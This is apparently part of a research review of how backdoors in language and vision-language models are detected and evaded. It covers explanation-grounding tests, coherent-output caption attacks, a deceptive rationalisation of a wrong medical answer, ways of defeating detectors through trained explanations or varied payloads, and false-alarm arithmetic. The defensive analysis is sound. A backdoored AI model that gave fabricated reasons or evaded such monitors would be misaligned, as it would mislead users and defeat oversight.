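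The study describes five backdoored models, but its results cover six. The sixth had learned to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present, so it is the only one that generates free text. Each cell gives the average score for clean inputs, then for triggered ones.

| Task and trigger | Clarity | Relevance | Coherence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Film reviews, word | 4.07 / 2.16 | 4.48 / 2.01 | 4.06 / 1.90 |
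| Film reviews, sentence | 4.08 / 2.48 | 4.52 / 2.25 | 4.05 / 2.18 |
| Film reviews, sentence structure | 3.85 / 2.32 | 4.17 / 2.55 | 3.77 / 2.19 |
| Tweets, word | 3.68 / 2.10 | 3.91 / 1.88 | 3.57 / 1.86 |
| Tweets, sentence | 3.22 / 2.37 | 3.65 / 2.46 | 3.04 / 2.13 |
| Harmful requests, word | 3.54 / 2.53 | 3.07 / 2.03 | 3.33 / 2.53 |

In one example, a review called a film "god awful" and ended with the trigger word "random". The model's explanation was that the reviewer used words like "random" to suggest that they enjoyed the movie. About 17% of the explanations for triggered inputs named the trigger as the reason.

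Two people also rated 100 explanations. They disagreed about how clear the explanations for triggered inputs were (3.60 and 1.96), but both rated their relevance near the minimum (1.13 and 1.14). So an explanation can be readable but give an irrelevant reason, which a fluency test would miss.

The researchers also checked whether the five explanations for an input agreed with each other. On the classification tasks, explanations for clean inputs were significantly more alike than those for triggered inputs. But for another model, DeepSeek-7B, the average similarity in meaning was 0.16 for clean inputs and 0.13 for triggered ones, which is probably too close to classify a single input. On the harmful requests, the one-sided test for similarity in meaning gave a p-value of 0.951, so the triggered explanations were, if anything, more consistent. That is discouraging for captioning, which is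 also a generation task.

It is also unclear how much of the damage comes from the backdoor and how much from the wrong label. As a control, the researchers gave triggered film reviews to a clean model, whose explanations scored 3.30 overall, compared with 1.96 for the backdoored model. But a clean model would label most of those reviews correctly, and a correct label is easier to defend. A better control would make the clean model explain why the "god awful" film got a positive review. If its explanations were just as poor, a defender would learn little more from reading a suspect model's explanations than from a second classifier that disagreed with the label.

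The same doubt applies to the study's detector. Given five labelled examples, GPT-4o sorted explanations from clean and triggered inputs with 97.5% accuracy. But the examples included the review and the label as well as the reason, and all the backdoored ones contained "random", so GPT-4o could have used that word or the incorrect label. It can't have relied on the word alone, because with the same examples it reached 96.5% on reviews with a sentence as the trigger. On tweets with a word trigger, accuracy fell to 82%. The study does not report separate detection and false-alarm rates.

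### Counting the words an explanation shares with the input

Liu and Zou (2026), in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, measure something narrower than the quality of the reasoning. "The acting is charming" is a plausible reason to call a review positive, but it is a poor explanation if the review never mentions the acting. Their test, Groundedness Drift, asks the model for a label and a one-sentence summary $r$, then checks how much of the summary comes from the input $x$:

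$$D(x) = 1 - \max\{G_{\text{lex}}(x, r),\; G_{\text{tfidf}}(x, r)\}$$

$G_{\text{lex}}$ is the share of the summary's content words that appear in the input. $G_{\text{tfidf}}$ is the summary's highest similarity to any single clause of the input, with more weight on distinctive words. For the review "i had to look away - this was god awful", the summary "God awful, had to look away" has a drift of 0. The summary "A charming story with strong acting" shares no content words with the review, so its drift is 1.

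The trigger is part of the input, so a summary that praises the word "random" gets credit for quoting it even if the reason it gives is silly, which means this does not test logic.

The defender runs the test on 256 clean examples and sets a separate threshold for each predicted label, so that about 5% of clean inputs exceed it. Separate thresholds help because a model may explain "sports" and "business" in different ways. The test needs one query per input and no access to the model's probabilities.

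Liu and Zou tried this on Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B with five datasets: two of film reviews and one each of questions, online comments and news articles. The triggers were a rare word, a pair of rare words, an inserted sentence, and a natural-sounding sentence about buying something in a shop with friends. They trained three models for each of the 40 combinations of model, dataset and trigger. Before the test, every attack worked at least 98.7% of the time.

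In 37 of the 40 combinations, no more than 2% of triggered inputs received the attacker's label and also passed the test. The average false-alarm rate was never above 3.7%. The one bad result was on Qwen, where half of the attacks using the natural-sounding sentence in news articles got through. Only 1% of the same attacks got through on Mistral, so the result seems to depend on how a particular model explains its answers.

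These results are excellent, but part of the success may come from missing summaries rather than invented reasons. The attacks trained the models to return a label. If a triggered model returned only the label, the missing summary would share no words with the input and would presumably get the maximum drift. Liu and Zou do not report how often this happened. The detection would still be real, but an attacker could defeat it by training the model to add a sentence.

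The paper is also inconsistent about how the thresholds were chosen. The main text says that the method's thresholds come only from the 256 calibration examples, but an appendix says that every detector in the comparison used a threshold chosen on the clean test inputs. This probably matters little, because the AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, was at least 0.94 in 39 combinations.

### Checking whether the reasoning supports the answer

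Li, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Chain-of-Scrutiny*, look for contradictions instead. They show the model one worked example that analyses every option of a multiple-choice question before choosing, then have it answer the user's question in the same way. GPT-4 compares the result with the original answer and flags an attack if any of these is true:

1. The new answer differs from the original one.
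2. The reasoning mentions a trigger or a special rule.
3. The reasoning contradicts the answer.

In one case, the model had to choose what an observer can estimate from an object's actual and apparent brightness. In analyzing the options, it wrote that size was not the only factor in brightness and that comparing the two values could give the distance. It then chose size because that was option C, which was always the attacker's target.

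With GPT-4 as the backdoored model, the method detected between 86% and 95% of attacks on four multiple-choice datasets. False alarms ranged from 3% on science questions to 57% on algebra. The first rule explains many of them, since working through a problem often changes and improves an answer even when there is no attack. Dropping that rule would reduce false alarms, and the attacks the method then missed would mostly be ones where the model's reasoning had led it back to the right answer.

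The same idea failed in most of Liu and Zou's experiments. They adapted Chain-of-Scrutiny to classification and allowed it a false-alarm rate of up to 5%. In 35 of the 40 combinations, at least 90% of triggered inputs still escaped detection and received the attacker's label.

The cut-off makes this look somewhat worse than it is. Many inputs had exactly the same score, and the test flagged only scores strictly above the cut-off, so it often flagged nothing. For the pair of rare words in online comments, Chain-of-Scrutiny on Mistral had an AUROC of 0.92 and still stopped no attacks. But its AUROC was below 0.8 in most combinations and sometimes below 0.5, so a better cut-off would not have made it reliable.

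The way the attacker plants the backdoor is a more likely explanation. Li and colleagues put their backdoors in the prompt, as an instruction to choose option C whenever "cf" appeared, rather than training them into the models. The rule was therefore in the model's prompt as it reasoned, and one answer mentions both the trigger and the given rule requiring option C. A model with a trained backdoor has no such instruction to repeat. Model size may also matter, since Li and colleagues warned that small models might not reason well enough for the method, and Liu and Zou used models with 7 billion parameters.

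### When the model gives good reasons

The prompt attacks also show how easily a capable model can rationalise a wrong answer. When Li and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a reason without giving it the worked example, they detected only 6% to 15% of attacks. One question was which vitamin the body needs to make blood-clotting proteins. The correct answer is vitamin K, but the backdoored model chose vitamin E and said that it plays a crucial role in balancing clot formation. A reader without medical knowledge would have no reason to object. The attacker's prompt had instructed the model to deceive in this way, by hiding the rule and giving other reasons.

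However, a model can rationalise its answer without being instructed to. *When Backdoors Speak* includes an explanation that acknowledges "bleak" and "desperate" as negative words, but cites the review's overall tone as evidence of an impactful and thought-provoking film. This is a decent argument for the wrong label and it quotes the review, so Groundedness Drift might well fail to flag it.

Liu and Zou test a model trained to explain its triggered answers well, which *When Backdoors Speak* does not do. They trained Qwen on news articles to return the attacker's label and an explanation that draws on the article. To counter this, they added a second stage, Unsupported Groundedness, for inputs that pass the first. The model must quote up to two passages that support its label, then classify the quotes alone, the article without the quotes, and up to five separate parts of the article. If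 the quotes support the label, the model should give the same label when it sees only the quotes.

The table gives AUROC for both stages. The last column shows the share of triggered inputs that evaded detection and received the attacker's label when the defender allowed false alarms on 10% of clean articles.

| Trigger | First stage, ordinary attack | First stage, trained explanations | Second stage, trained explanations | Attacks that got through (%) |
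| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rare word | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.66 | 50.6 |
| Inserted sentence | 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 63.3 |
| Pair of rare words | 0.97 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 60.4 |
| Natural-sounding sentence | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 46.2 |

Training the explanations made the first stage about as accurate as guessing. For the inserted sentence, it did worse than guessing, which means the triggered explanations tended to stay closer to the article than the clean ones. The second stage, which can take up to 12 queries per article, recovered some of the loss, but about half of the attacks still got through.

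The second stage is limited because the compromised model checks its own evidence. If the quoted passage contains the trigger, the backdoor can activate again and confirm the label. Liu and Zou's conclusion that explanations are "useful traces, not certificates" seems right. The method works against attackers who have not considered explanations, but they can evade it by changing the training data.

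### What captions would require

This method requires a captioning model that can explain its answers, and one fine-tuned only to describe photos may be unable to. If the model repeated the target text when asked for a reason, that would show insensitivity to the prompt, which Trap on Text checks for, rather than faulty reasoning.

The larger problem is that Groundedness Drift compares text with text, and a photo has no text to compare. The defender would need a separate system to list what is in the picture. Comparing the explanation with the caption would not be enough. If the model captions the dog on the beach as a bowl of soup and its explanation mentions a bowl on a table, the explanation matches the caption even though both are wrong.

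*Detecting Chain-of-Thought Hijacking in Backdoored Multimodal Large Reasoning Models* shows how much access to the image might help. It covers models that generate written reasoning about a picture before answering a multiple-choice question. The attacks train them to begin correctly and then turn to a wrong answer, often in the style of ordinary self-correction. The researchers tried two AI judges, one that read only the question and the reasoning and one that also saw the picture. With the false-alarm rate set to about 5%, these are the average detection rates over four attacks and two datasets per column:

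| Judge | Datasets used to train the attack | Other datasets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reads the reasoning only | 56 | 10 |
| Also sees the image | 91 | 35 |

The judges were different models, so the image may not account for the whole gap. Both judges did much worse on the other datasets, which contain mathematical and university-level questions. A judge that finds a question difficult can't easily tell a sabotaged argument from an ordinary mistake. Captions should be easier to judge, since checking whether a photo contains a banana takes no expertise.

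A trial on captions would need a general-purpose vision-language model, a question such as "Which part of the picture shows this?", and an independent judge that sees the image. It should include backdoors trained to answer that question convincingly, because those defeated the text version. It should also give the judge the caption without the explanation, to test whether the explanation improves detection.

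How much an explanation helps would probably depend on the attack. No part of a beach photo supports "bad model with backdoor injection", so a model without special training should struggle to justify the phrase. Shadowcast is harder to detect this way because the poisoned model, asked why it named Joe Biden in a photo of Donald Trump, could point to the man's face, suit and tie, which are all in the photo.

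## Attacks whose output stays coherent

Attackers have good reason to avoid odd captions. Lyu and colleagues designed both TrojVLM and VLOOD to produce captions that would closely resemble the correct ones if the target text were deleted. Both attacks met this goal on Flickr8k, where their captions scored close to a clean model's once the target text was removed.

However, the standard leaves out the words that the attacker added. The phrase "Bad model with backdoor injection" doesn't describe any photo, and it interrupts the sentence around it. ONION-R, which repeatedly deletes the word that most harms fluency, therefore cut the success of both attacks to below 3% using only the text, even though the captions kept the meaning of the picture.

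The VLOOD paper did not include such a test. It tested two defences, Spectral Signatures and Beatrix, which look for poisoned examples in a model's internal features, and Beatrix found only 3.57% of them. Prodhan, Hasan and Bhuiyan (2026) leave the same gap in *FreqDoor*, a more recent attack. They also insert the attacker's content into an otherwise normal response, and they expect the result to escape casual inspection. Their trigger is nearly invisible, and the attack succeeded on 99.6% of triggered Flickr8k images with BLIP-2. On two other models, Spectral Signatures did no better than guessing, with AUROCs of 0.485 and 0.463. But ONION-R does not examine the trigger, and hiding the trigger well does not hide a clumsy phrase in the caption.

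### Phantasia

Tran and Nguyen, who developed ONION-R, also designed an attack, Phantasia, to get past it. When the trigger is present, the backdoored model ignores the user's request and answers a question the attacker chose in advance. In the main captioning experiments, the hidden request was for an advertising slogan inspired by the scene. In visual question answering, it was a question about the most prominent colours. One triggered caption contains the words "look through the glass and see the world in a new light". The wording changes with the picture, so defenders have no fixed phrase to search for.

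ONION-R removed no words. Attack success was 20.42% on Flickr8k and 55.18% on a question-answering dataset, with and without the filter. The paper's table of defence results labels the second dataset OKVQA, probably by mistake, because the main results list 55.18% for VQAv2 and 73.07% for OKVQA.

It is slightly surprising that the filter changed nothing, because short texts often have high perplexity and an answer about colours may be only two or three words long. For the slogans, Tran and Nguyen's explanation is convincing: they are natural sentences with low perplexity, so they do not trigger the filter.

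Phantasia's success rate of 20.42% is not directly comparable with the near-100% rates of TrojVLM and VLOOD, because success is defined differently. When the target is a fixed phrase, an attack succeeds if the phrase appears. Phantasia's success depends on BERTScore, which measures how similar the output is to a reference answer to the hidden question. Many good slogans could suit a photo of a surfer, and most would share little wording with the reference. Answers about colours have far fewer possible wordings, which probably explains why the rates are so much higher in question answering.

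The 20.42% is only comparable with the scores of other attacks that pursue the same goal. Tran and Nguyen adapted four such attacks, including TrojVLM, VLOOD and Shadowcast, which scored between 12% and 16% on Flickr8k. But on a second measure, which uses a language model as a judge, every triggered caption from all five attacks did what the attacker wanted, and no clean caption did.

The older attacks could also produce slogans. TrojVLM was easy to expose when its target was a fixed phrase, but the adapted version met the attacker's goal on every triggered image. The published ONION-R results for natural output cover only Phantasia. Because the filter uses only the text, it would also have little to delete from the other attacks' slogans if they read as well as Phantasia's.

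### When STRIP-P still worked

STRIP-P blends a suspect image with others and examines the perplexity of the resulting captions. In a test where Phantasia's hidden question was "What is the largest object in this image?", STRIP-P reliably detected the attack when the form of the answer did not suit the task. For example, a captioning model might return just "A house", or a question-answering model might return a full sentence where a word or two would be normal. STRIP-P failed when the answer had the usual form.

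This pattern suggests that STRIP-P was detecting the format of the answer. The method is based on the idea that a trigger keeps the output constant while the image changes, but the largest object can change from one blend to the next whether the model names it in two words or ten. The two formats differ in typical perplexity, because a long answer that always begins with "The largest object in this image is" is easier to predict than a two-word caption. If this difference explains the detection, a defender could get much the same result by counting words.

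Tran and Nguyen also mapped the model's attention across the picture. While writing about a surfer, it attended to the person, the waves and the board, as a normal model would. They conclude that Phantasia can evade attention-based defences, but a few maps are weak evidence for this. CleanSight, for instance, uses the balance of attention between image and prompt, which might still be unusual in a model that ignores the user's question, even if it attends to the right parts of the picture.

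### Changing one word

An attacker can also change only one fact in a caption. Yuan, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue in *BadToken* that inserting a phrase at random can break the sentence, so their attack replaces a single word. In one example, a red traffic light becomes green in a description of a street for a self-driving car, and the rest of the description stays the same.

The attack was tested on LLaVA with five swaps: dog to cat, bird to airplane, cat to pig, car to ship, and apple to elephant. In captioning, which used 100 images, it succeeded on 97.4% of triggered images on average. In question answering, the average was 65.2%.

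To measure how well the rest of the text survived, Yuan and colleagues compared the backdoored model's output for each image with and without the trigger. These are the average similarities on the captioning task with dog to cat as the target:

| Model | Attack success | Similarity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Backdoor that did not take hold | 2% | 0.92 |
| BadToken | 98% | 0.76 |
| AnyDoor, fixed text | 56% | 0.56 |

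BadToken clearly preserves more of the description than replacing it with a fixed text does. But it still lowers similarity well below 0.92, the level measured when the trigger had almost no effect. Some of that drop must come from the swapped word, which may occur several times in a detailed description. The rest of the description probably changes a little too, so the attack only comes close to keeping everything else the same.

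The similarity score does not measure fluency, and neither of the two main defences in the paper (retraining on clean data and cleaning the image) examines the text. How odd the output reads should depend on the swap. "A cat runs along a sandy beach" and "the traffic light is green" are ordinary English, but "a ship waits at the traffic light" is strange enough that a language model might flag it.

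In *Concept-Guided Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models*, Shen, Lyu and colleagues (2025) describe a related attack, CGUB, that needs no added trigger because the model misdescribes any photo of a cat, often as a dog. The success rate with LLaVA was 98.9% on COCO, 70.5% on Flickr30k and 34.1% on Flickr8k.

The COCO figure overstates the attack's success. An attack counted as successful if a clean model's caption contained the word "cat" and the backdoored model's did not. The researchers had GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, sort the 174 successes. It classified only 126 as naming something else, 26 as using a correct synonym such as "kitten", and 22 as leaving the animal out.

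Shen and colleagues report caption quality, with a CIDEr of 118.5 on COCO compared with 137.9 for a clean model, but these scores cover the model's ordinary captions and don't show how well the false ones read. An attack without a special trigger is also easier to find, since anyone who tests the model on photos of cats will see the error.

### Replacing the scene

In *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) change the entire caption. Their attacker can choose a new target caption each time, long after the poisoning, and the model returns text with that meaning. The output can therefore be a good description of some other photo. The text can also differ from one image to the next, so a search for recurring phrases could fail too.

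Coherence can vary between outputs of the same attack. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (2025) includes an untargeted attack, which aims only to make LLaVA-1.5's output wrong. Some of the triggered captions are fluent, such as one about a cat sitting on a rug. Another is just "The term 'Truel'", and one answer to a question is a long string of repeated capital letters. A fluency test would probably catch the string of letters but miss the caption about the cat.

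### Fluency depends on the payload

A backdoor links a trigger to some behaviour, and the text produced when the trigger appears can be fluent. Fluency tests detect awkward output, which many attacks happen to produce.

The limit applies to any test that reads one caption and nothing else, however good its language model. Such a test amounts to a set $A$ of captions that it flags. If $P_{\text{trig}}$ is the distribution of captions for triggered images and $P_{\text{clean}}$ is the distribution for clean ones, then

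$$\text{detection rate} - \text{false-alarm rate} = P_{\text{trig}}(A) - P_{\text{clean}}(A) \le \max_{B}\,\bigl|P_{\text{trig}}(B) - P_{\text{clean}}(B)\bigr|$$

where $B$ ranges over all possible sets of captions. The right-hand side is the total variation distance between the two distributions. It is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they have no captions in common.

If a backdoor gave every triggered photo the correct caption of another photo, picked at random from the same collection, nearly every caption would be wrong, but as a group they would be exactly the captions that a clean model would produce. The distance would be 0, so every test of this kind would have a detection rate equal to its false-alarm rate. An attacker with the kind of control that Lin and colleagues describe could come close to this.

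If the attack outputs a fixed sentence, by contrast, the distance is close to 1, because a clean model almost never produces a sentence like "you are under attack". Some test of the text could therefore work very well, though it may not be a fluency test, since the sentence is good English. Repetition across images would expose the attack, and the excess certainty that ConfGuard detects might too. Both signs should weaken when the output varies, because the model then has no single text to memorise.

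### What a wrong caption must disagree with

An obvious objection to this argument is that a caption that serves the attacker has to be wrong in some way, so it can be checked against the photo. In the shuffled-caption example, a test of the text alone is useless, but comparing each caption with its image should expose most of them.

The reply holds for only some attacks, because text can be wrong without contradicting the picture. For example, a slogan about a surfer suits a photo of a surfer. Tran and Nguyen give a more dangerous example, in which a driver-assistance system has to identify the closest object and the backdoored model names the second closest, which is also in the scene. The table lists the comparison that seems best suited to each kind of output, based on prediction rather than testing.

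| Output | What is wrong | Useful comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Another scene (Lin and colleagues) | Almost everything | Whole caption with the image |
| Swapped word (BadToken, CGUB) | One object or property | Each word with the image |
| Slogan (Phantasia) | The type of text | Output with the user's request |
| Answer to a hidden question (Phantasia) | The question it answers | Answers to several questions about the same image |

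The first comparison should be the easiest, as long as the trigger doesn't mislead the scoring model. A swapped word is harder, because CLIPScore is less reliable when only one noun is wrong. The colour of a small traffic light in a wide street scene would probably be harder still.

For the slogans, the judge separated triggered from clean captions perfectly, which is encouraging, but it had been told what the attacker wanted. A defender could ask a more general question, such as whether the text is a plain description of the picture. An advertising slogan should fail that check, but a caption might pass if the attacker's hidden request was for a slightly different kind of description.

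Phantasia should be detectable by changing the question, which the published tests did not try. STRIP-P changes the image, and the backdoored model's answer changes with it, as a healthy model's would. If the question changed instead, the backdoored model should still list colours, and Trap on Text tests for this insensitivity to the prompt. A healthy model would be unlikely to answer "blue and white" both when asked how many people there are and when asked about the weather.

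The closest-object example is harder to catch. If the model is meant to answer only that question, the defender can't learn much by asking others. The defender would need a second model that can identify the closest object reliably enough to settle a disagreement between the two models.

An attack that makes the model omit something gives a detector even less to compare. Suppose a backdoored model describes a photo of a street as "a row of parked cars outside a shop" and leaves out the child stepping into the road. The description is true and fluent, and it answers the request. A detector would need a separate list of what the photo contains to find the omission, which would not by itself indicate an attack because ordinary captions often leave things out.

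## False alarms in ordinary use

Models without backdoors leave things out too, and they make many other mistakes. In *Similar Scores, Opposite Failures* (Khedia, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2026), trained annotators corrected 1,144 descriptions of short video clips by six recent models. Each description had a one-paragraph overview and a timeline of short passages. The annotators found an important omission in 17.9% of the timelines and a factual error in 33.9%.

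One clip showed a person wiping a tiled wall. Gemini 3.1 Pro mistook the person's two hands for two people and wrote that they "squeeze and twist the fabric together". The annotator's correction changed 58 of the overview's 77 words. A good test for semantic drift should flag this description, but the alert would be false because no attacker was involved.

Mistakes are also common in captions of still images. Annotators for *HalDec-Bench* (Saito, Shinoda and colleagues, 2026) checked detailed captions sentence by sentence and found errors in 6.5% of sentences by GPT-5, 7.6% by Gemini 3 Pro and 26.6% by ShareGPT, an open captioning model from 2023. GPT-5's captions averaged 4.5 sentences, or 0.29 wrong sentences each, so at most 29% of them contained an error. The share would be about 26% if errors were independent.

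Smaller open models often mention objects that aren't in the photo they are captioning. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared the objects mentioned in captions of 5,000 COCO photos with lists of what the photos contained. The share of invented objects was 15.1% for Gemma-4-E4B, 20.8% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 22.8% for LLaVA-1.5-13B, a larger version of a model often attacked in backdoor experiments. The matching was automatic, so some of the objects counted as invented are labelling mistakes.

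### Which tests would flag ordinary mistakes

A perplexity test would probably not flag most invented objects. When Saito and colleagues scored sentences with Llama-4, the wrong sentences tended to be more probable than the correct ones, whether the paired image was the right one or a random one. This makes sense if a model often invents objects that usually appear in such a scene, such as a fork on a dinner table.

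ConfGuard, which flags long runs of near-certain tokens, should also raise few alarms over inventions. Chen and colleagues found that models tended to be less certain when they named an object that wasn't there. The signal was moderate, with average AUROCs of 0.70 for the word's own improbability and 0.72 for entropy. An invented object is therefore more likely to interrupt a run of near-certain tokens than to extend it. (This does not contradict the Llama-4 result, which compares whole sentences under a different model.)

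Comparing the caption with the image is riskier, and a more precise test raises the risk of false alarms. TripletCLIP, a version of CLIP trained to notice how objects relate to each other, had an AUROC of only 0.53 on GPT-5's sentences, so it could hardly tell wrong sentences from right ones. The best checker, Gemini 3 Pro, reached 0.76. A coarse test could miss most of these subtle errors and still catch a caption about soup on a photo of a dog. A test sensitive enough to catch BadToken's single swapped word would also flag ordinary mistakes, and nobody could tell from the mismatch alone which ones an attacker had caused.

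Caption length also matters, because models invent more objects late in a description. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, a word's position alone predicted invented objects with an average AUROC of 0.80. A drift threshold set using one-sentence captions will probably raise more false alarms on paragraph-length descriptions.

When a captioning model misreads a shop sign as a string of letters that isn't a word, perplexity rises, which can cause a false alarm. The caption stays fluent if the model substitutes a different ordinary word. A correct reading can also cause a false alarm, because a caption that quotes a billboard saying "call this number now" contains the same odd phrase as an attack.

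### Loops, refusals and memorised text

Some models repeat themselves without any attack. *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models for Urdu Nastaliq Handwriting Recognition* (2026) counts an output as a loop if a phrase of two to four words occurs at least three times. When models corrected handwriting transcripts using the image, Qwen2.5-VL-7B looped in 3.37% of outputs and Qwen3-VL-8B in 1.42%. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite never looped in 2,465 outputs, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.12%.

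*LightOnOCR* (2026) uses data compression to find loops, since repetitive text compresses much more than ordinary text. Its model for reading documents looped in 1.14% of outputs, and further training that discouraged repetition lowered this to 0.50%. Both studies concern transcription. Loops may be rarer in captions, which are much shorter than transcribed pages and so give a model less opportunity to loop.

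A test that counts repeated phrases would flag nearly all of these outputs. ConfGuard might flag many of them too, because a loop becomes easier to predict with each repetition.

Other clean text is supposed to be predictable. A legal notice has one correct wording, and a model may decline many different requests with the same apology. Refusals are especially hard to interpret because they can also be an attacker's target text, as in one of the attacks that Li and colleagues tested. A polite refusal alone doesn't show whether a trigger or a safety rule produced it. Checking the request helps, since a refusal to describe a photo of a train is stranger than a refusal to help with a crime. But clean models also refuse harmless requests, and the Urdu study mentions five refusals by Claude Sonnet 5.

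Wang and colleagues tested whether memorised text triggers false alarms in ConfGuard by running it on 2,000 clean examples from the training data. On the chat dataset it flagged about 5.1% of them, almost the same share as for new prompts, and they conclude that memorisation does not affect the method. However, each clean example had appeared only two to five times in fine-tuning, whereas a famous speech or a software licence may appear hundreds of times in a language model's pretraining data. Their highest false-alarm rate, 60%, was for Qwen2.5-7B on questions they suspect the model had already seen, so stronger memorisation may well matter.

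The table gives the likely result of three tests on clean outputs of each kind. These are predictions from how the tests work, not measurements.

| Clean output | High perplexity | Near-certain run (ConfGuard) | Mismatch with the image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invented object | Rarely flagged | Rarely flagged | Flagged if the test is precise |
| Loop | Rarely flagged | Often flagged | Rarely flagged |
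| Misread sign | Flagged if the result isn't a word | Rarely flagged | Flagged if the test can read the sign |
| Accurate quotation of an odd sign | Often flagged | Rarely flagged | Rarely flagged |
| Stock refusal | Rarely flagged | Flagged if long enough | Often flagged |
| Memorised passage | Rarely flagged | Often flagged | Flagged unless the image contains it |

### One hundred attacks in a million outputs

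Laboratory test sets make false alarms look less important than they are. Wang and colleagues tested ConfGuard on equal numbers of inputs with and without triggers. On chat, it detected 99.3% of the inputs with triggers and raised false alarms on 5.27% of those without, so about 95% of the alerts in such a test are real.

The table applies the same rates, along with those of the perplexity baseline (54.3% and 15.0%), to a hypothetical live system that generates a million outputs, of which 100 are triggered. The baseline probably scored prompts instead of outputs, so its column mainly illustrates the arithmetic.

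| | ConfGuard | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attacks caught | 99 | 54 |
| False alarms | 52,700 | 150,000 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 0.19% | 0.04% |
| Same share if half of all inputs are triggered | 95% | 78% |

ConfGuard still catches almost every attack, but only about one alert in 530 is real. At 30 seconds per alert, a reviewer would need about 440 hours to check them all. Acting on alerts automatically would cut short about one clean answer in 19.

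The general formula shows how good a test would have to be. If $\pi$ is the share of outputs that are triggered, $D$ the detection rate and $F$ the false-alarm rate, then

$$\text{share of alerts that are real} = \frac{\pi D}{\pi D + (1 - \pi) F}$$

This equals one half when

$$F = \frac{\pi D}{1 - \pi} = \frac{0.0001 \times 0.993}{0.9999} \approx 0.0000993$$

ConfGuard would therefore need a false-alarm rate of about 0.01% on clean outputs, roughly 530 times lower than its rate on chat data. The perplexity baseline would need 0.0054%, about 2,800 times lower than its actual rate. Any test that catches most attacks needs a false-alarm rate about as low as the share of outputs that are triggered.

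Demonstrating such a low rate takes far more data than these studies used. A researcher would need about 30,000 clean outputs with no false alarms to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.01%. The chat test set had 500 examples, and the sleeper-agent study had 20 safe responses, which is too few to rule out a rate of one in seven.

Combining tests has limited benefit. Suppose the system raised an alert only when both ConfGuard and the perplexity baseline flagged an output. If their errors were independent, false alarms would fall to about 7,900, but the number of attacks caught would also fall to 54, so fewer than 1% of alerts would be real.

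The share of alerts that are real depends heavily on the assumption of 100 triggered outputs. Wang and colleagues distinguish rare triggers that the attacker enters from common words that ordinary users type, such as "Trump" in a backdoor meant to spread propaganda. If such a word appeared in 1% of a million prompts, ConfGuard would catch about 9,930 attacks and raise 52,200 false alarms, so 16% of its alerts would be real. At this false-alarm rate, half of the alerts would be real only if about 5% of all outputs were triggered.

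When triggers are rare, almost every alert is false, so a provider can get a good estimate of a test's false-alarm rate from the share of live outputs it flags, without labeling any. With 100 attacks in a million outputs, ConfGuard would flag 5.28% of all outputs, compared with its true false-alarm rate of 5.27%. The provider could use this estimate to choose a threshold at which the test produces only as many alerts as its staff can read, although it would then miss more attacks.

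### Judging a model by many outputs

A provider mainly needs to know whether its model has a backdoor, and it can pool alerts from many outputs to find out. Simply counting them would not work at these rates. In a million clean outputs, random variation in the number of ConfGuard alerts has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.0527 \times 0.9473} \approx 223$$

Replacing 100 clean outputs with triggered ones adds only about 94 alerts, which is well within normal variation. The provider would need about 50 million outputs before the excess reached three standard deviations. Even then, it would have to know the normal alert rate to within about 0.01 percentage points. A few more customers asking for legal notices could change the rate by more than that.

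Grouping alerts by their text is much more promising. If the target is fixed, about 99 of the 52,800 alerts contain the same unusual phrase. A reviewer could then read one example from each group instead of every alert. The detection rate matters less with grouping, because even a test that caught only half of the attacks would still produce a group of about 50 alerts.

The largest groups will usually be harmless, though. A refusal that makes up 0.1% of outputs occurs 1,000 times in a million. To separate stock wording from a backdoor's target text, the provider could run a few inputs from each group through a public version of the model from before fine-tuning. That model may write worse captions, but it should not insert "bad model with backdoor injection" into them.

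The inputs in a suspicious group may also reveal the trigger. If all the photos have the same small patch in one corner, the provider can add the patch to ten unrelated photos and generate captions with and without it. A phrase that appears in all ten captions with the patch and in none without it is far better evidence of a backdoor than any fluency score. A faint pattern spread over the whole image would be harder to find by eye.

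This approach requires the provider to store outputs and the images or prompts that produced them, which users may not want. It also works only if the attack produces the same text repeatedly. An attacker who uses a trigger once leaves no group of matching outputs, and neither does Phantasia, whose slogans change with the picture. If an attack replaces "dog" with "cat", the word is too common to stand out, but the provider could check whether the model confuses dogs with cats far more often than with other animals.

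Alerts are not always independent evidence. Khedia and colleagues calculated that, if errors were independent, annotators would have rejected every passage in about 4 of the video descriptions with exactly four timeline passages, but they did so in 34. One misreading can cause errors in every passage that depends on it, although difficult clips and strict annotators could also explain the pattern. *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (2026) describes similar clustering in answers about images, where the worst tenth of responses contained more than half of the erroneous text. A user who submits the same difficult photo 50 times could produce 50 matching alerts, so a provider should count distinct users and images.

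### What readers notice

Reviewers would make mistakes too. Khedia and colleagues' annotators recorded a factual error in 23.3% of descriptions when they judged the overview and 33.9% when they judged the timeline. For mistakes about camera movement, the figures were 2.7% and 12.8%. The timelines are longer and contain claims that the overviews don't, so part of the difference comes from the text. But Khedia and colleagues suspect that someone reading a whole paragraph may also accept an error that doesn't change the overall impression.

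Readers often disagree about where an error is. In the data that Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026) collected for *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, three annotators marked the mistakes in each response. *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* found that 80% to 86% of the marked text had been marked by only one annotator. Some of this is disagreement about boundaries. In an answer about a black sheep, all three annotators marked an invention, but one marked the entire response and the others marked only parts of it.

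Software has the same difficulty. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest based on the data. The best of the 27 teams reached an average overlap of 0.51 with the passages people had marked, where 1 would be a perfect match.

Mickus and colleagues also had people write answers that each contained a deliberate mistake, and annotators agreed more about these than about randomly chosen model outputs. A target phrase might be similarly easy to spot, particularly if it is unrelated to the picture. A swapped noun would be harder to spot because the reader has to look at the picture.

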